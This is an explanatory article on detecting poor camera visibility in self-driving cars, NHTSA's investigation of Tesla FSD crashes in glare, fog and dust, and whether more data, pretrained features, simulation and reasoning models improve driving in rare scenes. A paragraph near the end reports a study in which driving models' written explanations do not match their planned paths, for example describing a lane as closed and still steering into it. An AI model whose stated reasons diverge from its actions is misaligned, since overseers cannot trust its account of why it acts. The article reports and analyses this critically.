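### Using the network's own confidence

The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever the network's confidence in its answer drops below a threshold, such as 80 per cent. In the lorry example, that happens when $v$ is between about 0.33 and 0.67. The alarm would therefore sound in moderate fog, when the lorry is half visible, but stop in thick fog, when the network's confidence that nothing is there is high.

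Engineers can calibrate the system's probabilities, adjusting them until answers with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times out of ten. This requires labelled images, and the calibration holds only for a similar mix of scenes, so probabilities calibrated on clear roads may be unreliable in fog.

Low confidence can also have a harmless cause. At a fork where half the recorded drivers went each way, a well-trained network should assign each branch a probability of 50 per cent, even in perfect visibility. An alarm triggered by low confidence would go off at every such fork.

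### Disagreement among several networks

An ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, can help distinguish an ambiguous scene from an unfamiliar one. Engineers start each network from different random weights or train it on a different sample of the recordings. Their outputs then tend to match where the data settled the answer and may differ where it didn't. At a familiar fork, three networks might all give the left branch 50 per cent. In an unfamiliar scene they might give it 95, 50 and 5 per cent, which has the same average but a much wider spread.

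Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used such disagreement to plan a path as well as to raise an alarm. Each of their $K$ networks computes a likelihood $q_k(y \mid x)$, which measures how likely an expert driver would be to take path $y$ in scene $x$. The planner then chooses

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \Big[\min_k \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(G \mid y)\Big]$$

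The last term favours paths that end near the goal, $G$. Apart from that term, the planner scores each path by the lowest rating any network gives it, then picks the path with the highest score. The paper illustrates this with three networks and three paths.

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Network 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Network 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
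| Lowest rating | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Used alone, network 1 would choose path 1 and network 2 would choose path 2, and both paths end in a crash. The ensemble chooses path 3, which every network rates at 0.3 or higher.

To detect unfamiliar scenes, Filos and colleagues used the variance of the networks' ratings of a path:

$$u(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\log q_k(y \mid x) - \overline{\log q(y \mid x)}\Big)^2$$

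All the systems were trained in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested on kinds of road that the town didn't have. The table shows the percentage of drives that reached the destination without a crash or traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns (70 drives) | Hills (40) | Roundabouts (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, highest rating | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
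| Ensemble, average rating | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, lowest rating | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

The ensemble that used the most favourable rating did worse than a single network on turns and roundabouts, so having several networks wasn't enough by itself. Using the average or the lowest rating worked better, with little difference between the two given the margins of error. Even the best version failed at more than half of the roundabouts.

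For each method, Filos and colleagues then collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the method's uncertainty four seconds before the crash. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning of a crash, but the single network's likelihood was not.

These tests changed the shape of the road but not the visibility, and disagreement between networks may work less well in fog. Networks trained only on clear recordings may all have learned that an image without vehicle features contains no vehicle. They might put the probability that the lorry is there at 5, 7 and 9 per cent, agreeing closely on a wrong answer. An ensemble of five networks also needs about five times the computation of one, and the computer has to produce a new result several times a second. Sharing the early layers reduces the computation but makes the networks more likely to make the same mistakes.

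In another version of the planner, the car hands control to an expert when the variance exceeds a threshold, and learns from what the expert does. On the hardest tasks, success rates rose after up to three demonstrations. But the expert was CARLA's autopilot, which responds instantly, while a human driver would need time to take over.

### Distance from the training data

A detector can also compare the features of a new image with those of the training images. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features that the network computes from image $x$, $\mu$ their average over the training data, and $\Sigma$ a matrix that records how much they vary, separately and together. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is

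$$D(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu)}$$

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the feature averages 0.5 in training with a standard deviation of 0.1, an image with a value of 0.9 is four standard deviations away, and the detector raises an alarm.

The measure depends on what the features retain. A network trained to find vehicles may discard the greyness of the image as irrelevant. The lorry in fog then has a $v$ of 0.17, close to the 0 of an ordinary empty road, so the detector does not flag it. In other cases the detector flags things that don't matter, such as a bus with a new advertisement on its side.

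### A network that looks for bad visibility

The more direct approach is to train a separate classifier on images labelled as clear or degraded. This classifier can keep the information about greyness that the driving network discards, because greyness helps it tell the two kinds of image apart. The camera-reliability estimate by Park and colleagues also depended on such labels. Tesla uses classifiers of this kind, two of which appear in NHTSA's correspondence with the company as "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

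A visibility classifier is itself a learned network and can fail on unfamiliar input. If its training images contain plenty of fog but little dust, it may mistake a dust cloud for a pale sky. The labels are also hard to define. Visibility of 100 metres is ample at 50 km/h but barely enough at 108 km/h, so the same image could be labelled good or poor visibility depending on the car's speed.

A map or a second type of sensor can reveal a failure that isn't apparent from the camera images. If a stored map shows a large sign 80 metres ahead and the cameras don't detect it, they probably can't see that far, unless somebody has removed the sign. Similarly, if radar picks up an echo from 60 metres away, where the cameras show open road, the cameras may be missing something. Neither check requires earlier recordings of the same kind of fog, but the first needs an accurate map and the second needs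 the extra sensor.

### Why most warnings would be false

Even a good classifier runs into trouble because poor visibility is rare. Suppose it affects 1 minute of driving in 1,000. A classifier detects 95 per cent of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. The chance that a warning is correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

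In 100,000 minutes of driving, the driver gets 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. That is one false alarm every 100 minutes on average, and about ten for each real case. Most drivers would soon learn to ignore the warning, and if the car also brakes each time, it risks being hit from behind.

The developer can demand stronger evidence before the car gives a warning. The next table continues the invented example with three settings.

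| Poor-visibility minutes detected | False-alarm rate in clear minutes | False alarms per 100,000 minutes | Missed minutes per 100,000 | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 999 | 5 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 100 | 20 | 44% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 10 | 50 | 83% |

With the strictest setting, drivers would find the warnings far more credible, but the car would miss half of the dangerous minutes. Developers face steady pressure to raise the threshold because drivers notice false alarms every week and complain about them, while a missed case usually passes without a crash or a complaint.

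Waiting for several bad frames in a row also reduces false alarms, but it delays the warning. A car at 108 km/h travels another 60 metres while the software waits for two seconds of consistent evidence.

Using background information is an easier improvement. If a weather service reports fog nearby and poor visibility is expected in 1 minute out of 10, 91 per cent of the warnings at the most sensitive setting are correct, with no change to the classifier. Glare is partly predictable, since the software can calculate the sun's position relative to the car from the time and the car's location and heading.

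The same arithmetic can make a weak detector look good in testing. The classifier whose warnings are right 9 per cent of the time on the road would be right 99 per cent of the time on a test set where half the images are foggy. A developer therefore needs to know how often fog, glare and dust occur in ordinary driving, as well as the classifier's test score.

### The investigation of Tesla's FSD

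On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into whether FSD responds properly to poor visibility in about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles. Tesla had reported four crashes in which a car with FSD switched on entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car hit and killed a pedestrian.

Tesla built its degradation detection when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and sent it to existing cars as a software update. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the detection system. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the work, although NHTSA doesn't say so.

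By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including one death. In those it had reviewed, the software either did not detect the conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which implies that it would probably have made no difference to the other six.

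Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. We would expect this if the network treated a faded vehicle as empty road, as in the lorry example, but NHTSA has not published the software's internal probabilities, so other explanations remain possible.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which could lead it to seek a recall. It raised its count of vehicles equipped with FSD to 3,203,754, partly because it had added the 2025 and 2026 model years, but it has not found that all of them share a defect. The agency is concerned about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated", and it planned to examine six more recent incidents.

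Nine crashes can't be turned into a failure rate because the count doesn't include the distance that cars drove with FSD in poor visibility. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes with FSD uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

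On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests. The requests show what the agency wants to find out and are not findings.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The agency asked how many images Tesla used to train and test the two visibility classifiers, and how many of those images show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for the classifiers' thresholds and their counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses. A separate request covers every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. Tesla has to describe any trade-offs, including changes in how many real cases the software missed.

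The letter also refers to a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert would make sense if most alerts were false, but drivers would also be more likely to miss a real one. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to recognise the alert and respond. It also asked whether drivers can swipe the alerts away.

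NHTSA also asked Tesla for the emails, test records and safety assessments connected with a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation. NHTSA wrote that the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the request is directly about the decision to remove radar. The document's contents are not public, so it is unclear whether it was an argument for keeping radar, a description of particular crashes or something else.

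NHTSA also listed 15 public statements and asked whether each was accurate, whether tests supported it and whether it implied more automation than the car has. In one, Tesla replied to a customer's video by saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A video of one successful drive doesn't show that the system is reliable in those conditions, because even if it failed on one such drive in twenty, the other nineteen drivers could post similar videos.

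### Tesla's position and its reply

Tesla's main technical answer to glare is to use raw sensor data, which it calls direct photon counting. In April 2025, it told investors that this eliminates degradation from glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the change or which cars had it. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for test results and an assessment of whether the change would have helped in each crash. Even if the change works against glare, it doesn't remove fog or dust.

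Tesla's documents clearly make the driver responsible. A footnote on its website states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. In an email to the company, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, noted that the manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Topka asked how these instructions fitted with a new feature and with conflicting public statements, and was concerned that the feature would encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

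Transport Topics reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment when the agency upgraded the investigation. Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the details of each crash and the measures against false alarms. Answers about public statements, the yellow warning and the two classifiers were still due in August.

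Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and much of their content may stay secret. In an earlier investigation of Autopilot, the company asked to keep its entire response confidential, according to Carrier Management (2021). Under the July letter, Tesla must provide a redacted public version of any file it wants to keep confidential. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

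### From a warning to a braking car

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough road. If a car travels at speed $v$, $t$ seconds pass between the first sign of danger and the moment the brakes act, and the brakes slow the car at a rate $a$, the distance it needs to stop is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

On a dry road, $a$ is about 6.9 metres per second squared. Braking from 108 km/h takes 65 metres, and every second of delay adds 30. With a total delay of four seconds, the car needs 185 metres, nearly twice the visibility in the earlier fog example. To stop within 100 metres after a four-second delay, it would have to enter the fog at no more than 67 km/h.

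The software takes time to recognise the poor visibility, decide to warn and issue the alert. The driver then takes time to notice the alert, look up, work out what is wrong and brake. NHTSA asked Tesla how long each of the software's steps takes, starting from the moment the obstruction first comes into view.

Small differences in when a warning comes and how quickly the driver brakes can greatly change the speed of a crash. If a warning comes four seconds before a car travelling at 108 km/h would reach a stationary lorry, a driver who brakes after two seconds hits the lorry at about 31 km/h, and one who brakes after three seconds hits it at about 80 km/h. If the warning comes one second before impact, even a driver who reacts within that second has no time to slow the car.

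A supervising driver can see fog and low sun through the windscreen without a warning, but can't tell how much the cameras can see. Dirt on an outside lens may be out of sight, and glare can affect a camera differently from a person who has lowered the sun visor. The car also keeps steering smoothly as visibility falls, so the driver may not notice a problem from the way it drives. A driver who has heard that FSD works in all conditions has less reason to step in.

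The time a person needs also depends on attention. Filos and colleagues chose their four-second window using research on drivers' reaction times, but the driver at Mountain View took no action in six seconds. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identified 211 crashes involving Autopilot in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. It found that such crashes are often severe when the driver is disengaged and Autopilot cannot handle the situation, because neither reacts appropriately.

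On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on at impact. A sleeping driver won't notice a silent yellow warning, however early it appears.

*Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (Teslarati, 2026) reports that the November release notes for Tesla's newest software list improved speed handling in bad weather, which could shorten the distance the car needs to stop. The notes also list less strict driver monitoring in the higher-speed driving profiles, where the car travels farther during each second of inattention. The update also adds a generated live view of the car's surroundings. A generated picture can look sharp when the camera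 images behind it are not, so drivers should be wary of using it to judge how well the car can see.

NHTSA has also asked how Tesla recruited participants for any studies of reaction time. Volunteers who know that a test is coming, or engineers who know the system's weaknesses, would probably react sooner than a customer on an ordinary drive.

### When nobody can take over

A missed detection is more serious in a driverless car, because nobody inside has the job of catching it. If a detector misses 5 per cent of dangerous episodes and an attentive supervising driver successfully takes over in 90 per cent of those, the combined failure rate is 0.5 per cent. Without the driver, the detector would have to catch 99.5 per cent of episodes to do as well.

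Even when the car detects the problem, stopping is not always safe, because a stationary car in a motorway lane in fog is a hazard to everyone behind it. Slowing gently from 108 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 15 seconds and 225 metres. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, most of that road is out of sight when the car begins to slow. To reach the shoulder, the car needs other sensors that still work, a stored map and an accurate position, or at least a path it planned before visibility dropped.

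The car can make this easier by continuously estimating how far it can see and keeping its speed low enough to stop within that distance, instead of waiting for a classifier to cross a threshold. A false alarm that slows the car from 108 to 90 km/h for one minute loses only about ten seconds, so the developer can use a much more sensitive detector than one that interrupts a driver. Driver-assistance systems could do the same, although a car that slows for no visible reason on a fast road still annoys people and may surprise the driver behind.

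The operator of a driverless fleet can also keep its cars off the road when bad weather is forecast, as Waymo did before the November storms in San Francisco. Carmakers have less control over when customers drive. They can prevent the system from switching on in fog, but only if the car has information about the fog.

EA26002 covers driver-supervised versions of FSD, and its central question is whether the system warned the driver in time. Tesla's taxis without a safety driver have nobody at the wheel to warn, so the software has to slow or stop the car.

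## How much more data, better features and simulation help

A car that detects fog can slow down or stop, but to get through the fog it needs a network that drives well in scenes unlike its training data. Developers try to achieve this with more recordings, image features learned from a wider range of pictures, and simulated scenes.

### Changing one condition at a time

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) measured how much a driving network's performance drops when particular conditions change. They described each scene by whether it was rural or urban, the season, the weather, whether it was day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained most of their networks only on rural roads on dry summer days with cars, then changed one, two or three of these factors in the tests.

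The tests were closed-loop because they ran in VISTA, a simulator that starts from recordings of real drives and redraws the camera view as the simulated car moves off the recorded path. Each run lasted up to 200 steps at 30 frames a second, or about 6.7 seconds, and a network succeeded if no failure ended the run early.

| Single change | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
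| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |

The 7 per cent drop for rain may not be comparable with the other figures, because it may come from one good network instead of an average. In the paper's detailed results, only one test changed rain alone, and its network had already trained on dry city streets and used strong pretrained features. That network succeeded in 93.1 per cent of runs, which matches the 7 per cent drop.

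### Features from other pictures

Some of the networks learned only from the driving recordings. The best of these was a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. Others combined a large network, already trained on general images and kept fixed, with a small transformer that learned to steer from its output. Among the large networks, DINO learned its features from unlabelled images, CLIP by matching images to captions, and BLIP-2 by connecting an image network to a language model.

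| Network | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Small vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Transformer with DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

Both small networks had succeeded in every run under their training conditions. A network trained only on summer days can find the edge of the road by the green of the verge, but that cue disappears at night. Large image collections include many kinds of light and scenery, so features pretrained on them probably depend less on colour and brightness. These features still can't restore a lane line that fog has removed from the image.

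Pretrained features also take longer to compute. The small transformer needed about 17 milliseconds per image, DINO about 40, CLIP about 67 and BLIP-2 about 2,355. A car at 108 km/h travels 71 metres while BLIP-2 processes one image.

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that networks with pretrained features stay above roughly 85 per cent after two or three changes. The table doesn't quite support this, because DINO and CLIP both fell below 85 per cent after two changes. The scores also rise unexpectedly from two changes to three.

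The detailed results for BLIP-2 explain the rise. Its one-change average covers five test conditions, its two-change average covers seven and its three-change average covers only three. Its worst score, 60.6 per cent in a city in dry daylight, counts towards the one-change average, while the three-change average includes no city scenes in dry daylight. BLIP-2 scored 84.8 per cent in the city at night and 80.7 per cent in rain. Darkness and rain shouldn't make a city easier, so the dry daytime recordings probably showed more difficult streets.

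Even 90 per cent is a low success rate for runs this short. If each 6.7-second stretch had an independent 10 per cent chance of failure, the car would drive for a minute without failing only 39 per cent of the time. The networks received no route command, and the study didn't test lane splits or merges.

BLIP-2 scored 99.1 per cent on snowy rural roads after training only in summer. But "snow" was a single category that didn't separate ploughed roads from those with hidden markings, so the score may not hold when the markings are hidden.

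### What training in snow taught the network

To find out which recordings are best for training, the researchers gave the small vision transformer five drives from one season at a time.

| Training recordings | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, dry | 65.5% | 50.0% | 36.3% | 52.4% |
| Winter, snow | 98.0% | 49.1% | 40.5% | 50.9% |
| Spring, dry | 77.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% | 45.4% |

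Mallak and Maalouf suggest that the network learned from snow to ignore changes that don't matter for driving. A simpler explanation is that the 98 per cent may reflect only a switch from cars to animals, with the snow still there. Going from snowy winter to dry summer counts as two changes, season and weather. In the paper's detailed results, the only condition that is a single change from a snowy rural day with cars is a snowy rural day with animals.

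If the winter network was tested in the same conditions, its 98 per cent result came from the kind of snow it had trained on. Dry roads differed from its training conditions in two ways, and it succeeded on them about half the time. Across all new conditions it did slightly worse than the summer network, so the experiment gives little reason to treat snow recordings as a general remedy.

The paper also attributes a gain of 11.8 points to extra data, from 45.4 per cent with five drives to 57.2 with fourteen, but the five drives were from spring and the fourteen from summer. Five summer drives gave 52.4 per cent, so the gain within summer was 4.8 points. A single autumn drive gave 51.5 per cent, more than the five spring drives.

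### The argument for a large fleet

Tesla argues that a large enough fleet will record even rare scenes. In *The Future of Transport*, Tesla says FSD is trained on over 100 years of driving from a fleet of more than six million cars, which together experience a lifetime of driving every ten minutes. Elluswamy estimates that the fleet generates 500 years of driving a day, from which software selects the most valuable samples (Teslarati, *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). In January 2026, Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026).

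Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that collecting every unusual case "doesn't work very well" because cars keep meeting new ones. According to *Dash2Sim* (2026), each extra hour of fleet driving yields mostly common scenes, so rare events become increasingly expensive to collect. Unusual objects, road layouts, behaviour and weather also often occur together.

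Complete coverage is so hard because unusual features can occur in many combinations. Suppose there are 100 such features, such as low sun, a worn line or a row of cones, and each appears independently in 1 per cent of miles. By Tesla's count, people in the United States drive its cars by hand for over 30 billion miles a year. The table shows how often a particular set of features would occur together over that distance.

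| Features in the same mile | Number of possible sets | Encounters with a given set per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 3 million |
| 3 | 161,700 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 300 |
| 5 | 75 million | 3 |
| 6 | 1.2 billion | 0.03 |

The fleet would record every combination of three unusual features many times, but hardly any of the combinations of six. About one mile in 2,000 would have six or more unusual features. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would drive about six such miles, usually with a combination that the fleet had not recorded that year. Real features aren't independent, so some combinations are much more common than this estimate implies and others are rarer.

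Data from a large fleet can still be enough if a network that has learned driving conditions separately can handle them together. Mallak and Maalouf found mixed evidence when they added rural nights and dry city days to the BLIP-2 network's training. Success on rainy city streets rose from 80.7 to 93.1 per cent, although the training still included no rain. On city streets at night with animals, it rose only from 86.0 to 86.8 per cent, although the network had now trained on both night driving and city driving.

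### Do rare scenes improve as fast as common ones?

A scaling study trains the same kind of network on increasing amounts of data and fits a curve to the results. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 to 8,192 hours of recordings from more than ten countries, with separate regions for training and testing. The network used front-camera images and a command for the next manoeuvre to predict the car's path over three seconds.

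They measured the position error at the end of that path and scaled it so that the largest error for each manoeuvre was 1. With $x$ hours of recordings, the fitted curves are

$$E_{\text{keep}} = 0.546 + 1.422\,x^{-0.413}, \qquad E_{\text{change}} = 0.644 + 0.873\,x^{-0.348}$$

for keeping and changing lanes, and

$$E_{\text{turn}} = 1.365\left(\frac{1}{x} + 0.0004\right)^{0.110}$$

for turning. "Turning" covers every place where one lane leads into several, so it should include lane splits as well as ordinary junctions. In the first two curves, the constant is a floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The last two columns below follow from the curves.

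| Manoeuvre | Share of recordings | Error with 8,192 hours | Reduction since 16 hours | Further reduction with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane | 91.8% | 0.88 m | 42% | 6% |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.73 m | 41% | 3% |
| Changing lane | 3.0% | 1.54 m | 30% | 6% |

Rare manoeuvres don't always improve more slowly than common ones. The error in turns shrank by about the same proportion as the error in lane keeping, but it still ended about twice as large, and its curve had begun to flatten. Lane changes improved less. The study has no separate curves for snow, fog or worn markings, although 5 per cent of the recordings came from snowy or icy roads.

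The curves describe one network and one mix of recordings, so their floors are not limits on learned driving in general. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the error in turns by 3.5 per cent, more than the fitted curve implies. A larger network reached the smaller one's final overall error with about 3,000 hours of data. It needed 78 per cent less data to match the smaller network on lane changes and 64 per cent less on lane keeping.

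For the smaller network, Naumann and colleagues estimated that reducing the overall error by another 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours of recordings. A 3 per cent reduction would take 29,000 hours, and a 5 per cent reduction 273,000. At the average speed in these recordings, 273,000 hours is about 13 million kilometres, which Tesla's American drivers cover in under three hours. A fleet that size could easily record that much driving, but the extra recordings would help little if they had the same mix of scenes.

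Lower error did not always mean better driving. In a closed-loop simulation of two motorway scenes with little traffic, the distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped increasing at around one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. Adding image variations and enlarging the planning part of the network didn't help. The researchers attribute the plateau partly to mistakes that took the car into positions missing from the recordings.

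Waymo got a more encouraging result with 447,000 hours of human driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks of different sizes to forecast the movements of the car and other road users. The lowest loss achievable with computing budget $C$ followed

$$L(C) = a\,C^{\,b} + L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is again a floor. The best use of a tenfold larger budget was to make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. In closed-loop simulation, failures also became less frequent as the budget grew. A failure was a collision, or much more or less progress than the human driver had made.

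The networks in that study received the positions of road users, the layout of the road and the state of traffic lights from other software, and didn't process camera images. The results therefore suggest that more data and computation improve decisions once the scene is known, but don't show whether either helps a system find a snow-covered lane. Baniodeh and colleagues divide their loss curves by type of road user, not by how rare the scene is. They suggest that driving may need more data than language does because some driving behaviour is uncommon.

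Tesla's mileage is also evidence against a fixed threshold at which a system becomes autonomous. FSD passed 18 billion miles in November 2026, 7.17 billion of them in cities, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. A driver supervised all of those miles. Electrek had already argued that no particular mileage makes a system autonomous, because not all data is equally useful. Waymo operates without drivers and has driven little more than 200 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* compares that total with the 10 million driven by Tesla's robotaxis. But Waymo also has lidar, radar and stored maps, so comparing the two companies doesn't isolate the effect of data.

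Tesla publishes crash rates as evidence that FSD is safer than manual driving, but they can't show whether FSD has improved in rare scenes, because the company breaks them down only by severity and by highway or other driving. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman also objects to the comparison with manual driving, partly because the cars in it without active safety features are Teslas from before 2014.

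### Collecting the right scenes

If common scenes dominate the recordings, a developer can select the rare ones. Suppose lane splits make up 1 per cent of an 8,000-hour collection, and the error at splits is proportional to $n^{-0.35}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded splits. Doubling $n$ then reduces the error by about 22 per cent. The developer can double $n$ by adding either 8,000 hours of ordinary driving or 80 hours of splits.

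The fleet may still have to drive the 8,000 hours to find those 80, unless the developer sends cars to places with many splits. But the developer doesn't have to store, label or train on the rest. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier research in which adding rare scenes worked better than adding scenes at random.

Companies already discard most of what they record. Laura Major, who runs the driverless taxi company Motional, said in 2026 that less than 1 per cent of its fleet's data is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Musk estimated that one mile in 10,000 is useful for Tesla, according to Teslarati. At that rate, 18 billion miles would contain 1.8 million useful ones.

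*nuReasoning* (2026) used an AI model to help select clips for its dataset, scoring more than 100,000 thirty-second candidates from 1 for normal driving to 10 for extremely rare and dangerous scenes. Engineers had already filtered the recordings, but normal driving still made up 44 per cent of the candidates. Human experts accepted 82 per cent of the clips that passed the automatic screening, and the final dataset contains 20,000 clips, or about 167 hours.

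A company that selects scenes automatically can easily find those in which a driver took over or braked hard. It is less likely to find those in which the network was wrongly confident but did no harm, such as when it confidently detected an empty road in fog and the road happened to be empty. It also can't select a scene that no car has recorded.

### Adding weather to clear recordings

Image generators can turn a clear recording into a snowy or foggy one much faster than a fleet can collect real ones. The best evidence that this helps comes from lane-detection tests by Zhao and colleagues, because the gains carried over to real photographs, whereas Gamerdinger and colleagues tested only in a simulator.

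The method works for lane detection because the painted lines stay in the same place when the weather changes. Driving is harder because the right path may change. If software whitens the road in a summer recording, the human driver's path and speed still suit dry asphalt. A planner trained on this footage may learn to drive through snow at summer speed, in a lane that real winter traffic would not use. To correct this, developers need recordings of people driving in snow or a simulation with realistic grip and traffic.

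### Generated worlds

Some simulators rebuild a recorded scene in three dimensions and let the car take a different path through it. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) notes that these simulators depend on what the original cameras captured and struggle with new or fast-changing scenes. If the car turns down a street that the cameras never recorded, the simulator has no data to render it. A generative world model generates the missing images from learned predictions and updates them as the car moves.

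Waymo (2026) introduced a world model of this kind in February. It is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, which was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, alter the road layout and traffic lights, or convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would record. The examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded cul-de-sac. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a newer and more realistic model.

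Waymo gave no figure for how much this simulation improves its cars' driving on real roads. Starting in April, two months after the announcement, its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo hasn't said whether it had simulated similar closures, so these failures don't show that simulation is ineffective. But even if engineers can generate almost any scene, they still have to work out which ones to generate.

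Other developers use generated scenes to fill known gaps. *FPD-Drive* (2026) added 158,800 scenes to about 240,000 existing ones. All but 1,800 of the new scenes had a command to go left or right, because turns were underrepresented. *OpenLongTail* (2026) converts videos from different sources into multi-camera training data, including scenes where workers or police officers direct traffic by hand. In its closed-loop examples, a policy trained on the extra scenes kept to the drivable area better and avoided unsafe encounters.

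Simulation can also supply badly behaved road users. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trained driving policies against generated traffic designed to cause trouble, then tested them on dangerous scenes from recordings of real traffic. These policies had fewer near misses than policies from other training methods. This is good evidence that training in generated traffic carries over to real traffic situations, although it doesn't test whether cameras can detect the vehicles in bad weather.

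A world model is also a learned network, with its own gaps. If its training videos show mostly competent driving, it may not accurately predict what happens when the car steers towards a barrier. It can also generate snow that looks convincing but affects lidar unrealistically, a mismatch that Yang and Bos found in earlier simulators.

### Models that reason in language

Olson suggests building a system that can reason about new cases rather than trying to collect every case. New drivers need only a few hours of lessons because they already understand a lot about how people behave. Similarly, a model trained on text as well as images might infer that a row of cones and a flashing arrow mean a lane is closed, even if it has never encountered that arrangement. Such reasoning could help most in roadworks, where temporary signs and human gestures override the painted lines.

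A model's reasoning helps only if the car acts on it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 nine-second scenes, selected largely for bad weather, roadworks, closures and other rare events. As the title indicates, the models' planned paths do not yet reliably match their explanations. For example, a model might correctly write that a lane is closed and still plan a path into it.

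One possible cause is that training can reward a plausible explanation and a path close to the human driver's whether or not the two agree. The explanation is then weak evidence of why the car chose its path. Engineers could test for agreement by changing the explanation and checking whether the path changes too, or encourage it by penalising paths that contradict the explanation during training.

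Neither this result nor the general argument for reasoning establishes how much language models improve driving on real roads. The models' explanations also depend on the same camera images as the rest of the system. A model can't deduce the exact position of a lane line hidden by fog, but it might infer from an exit sign that a fork is near and slow the car before the fork is visible.
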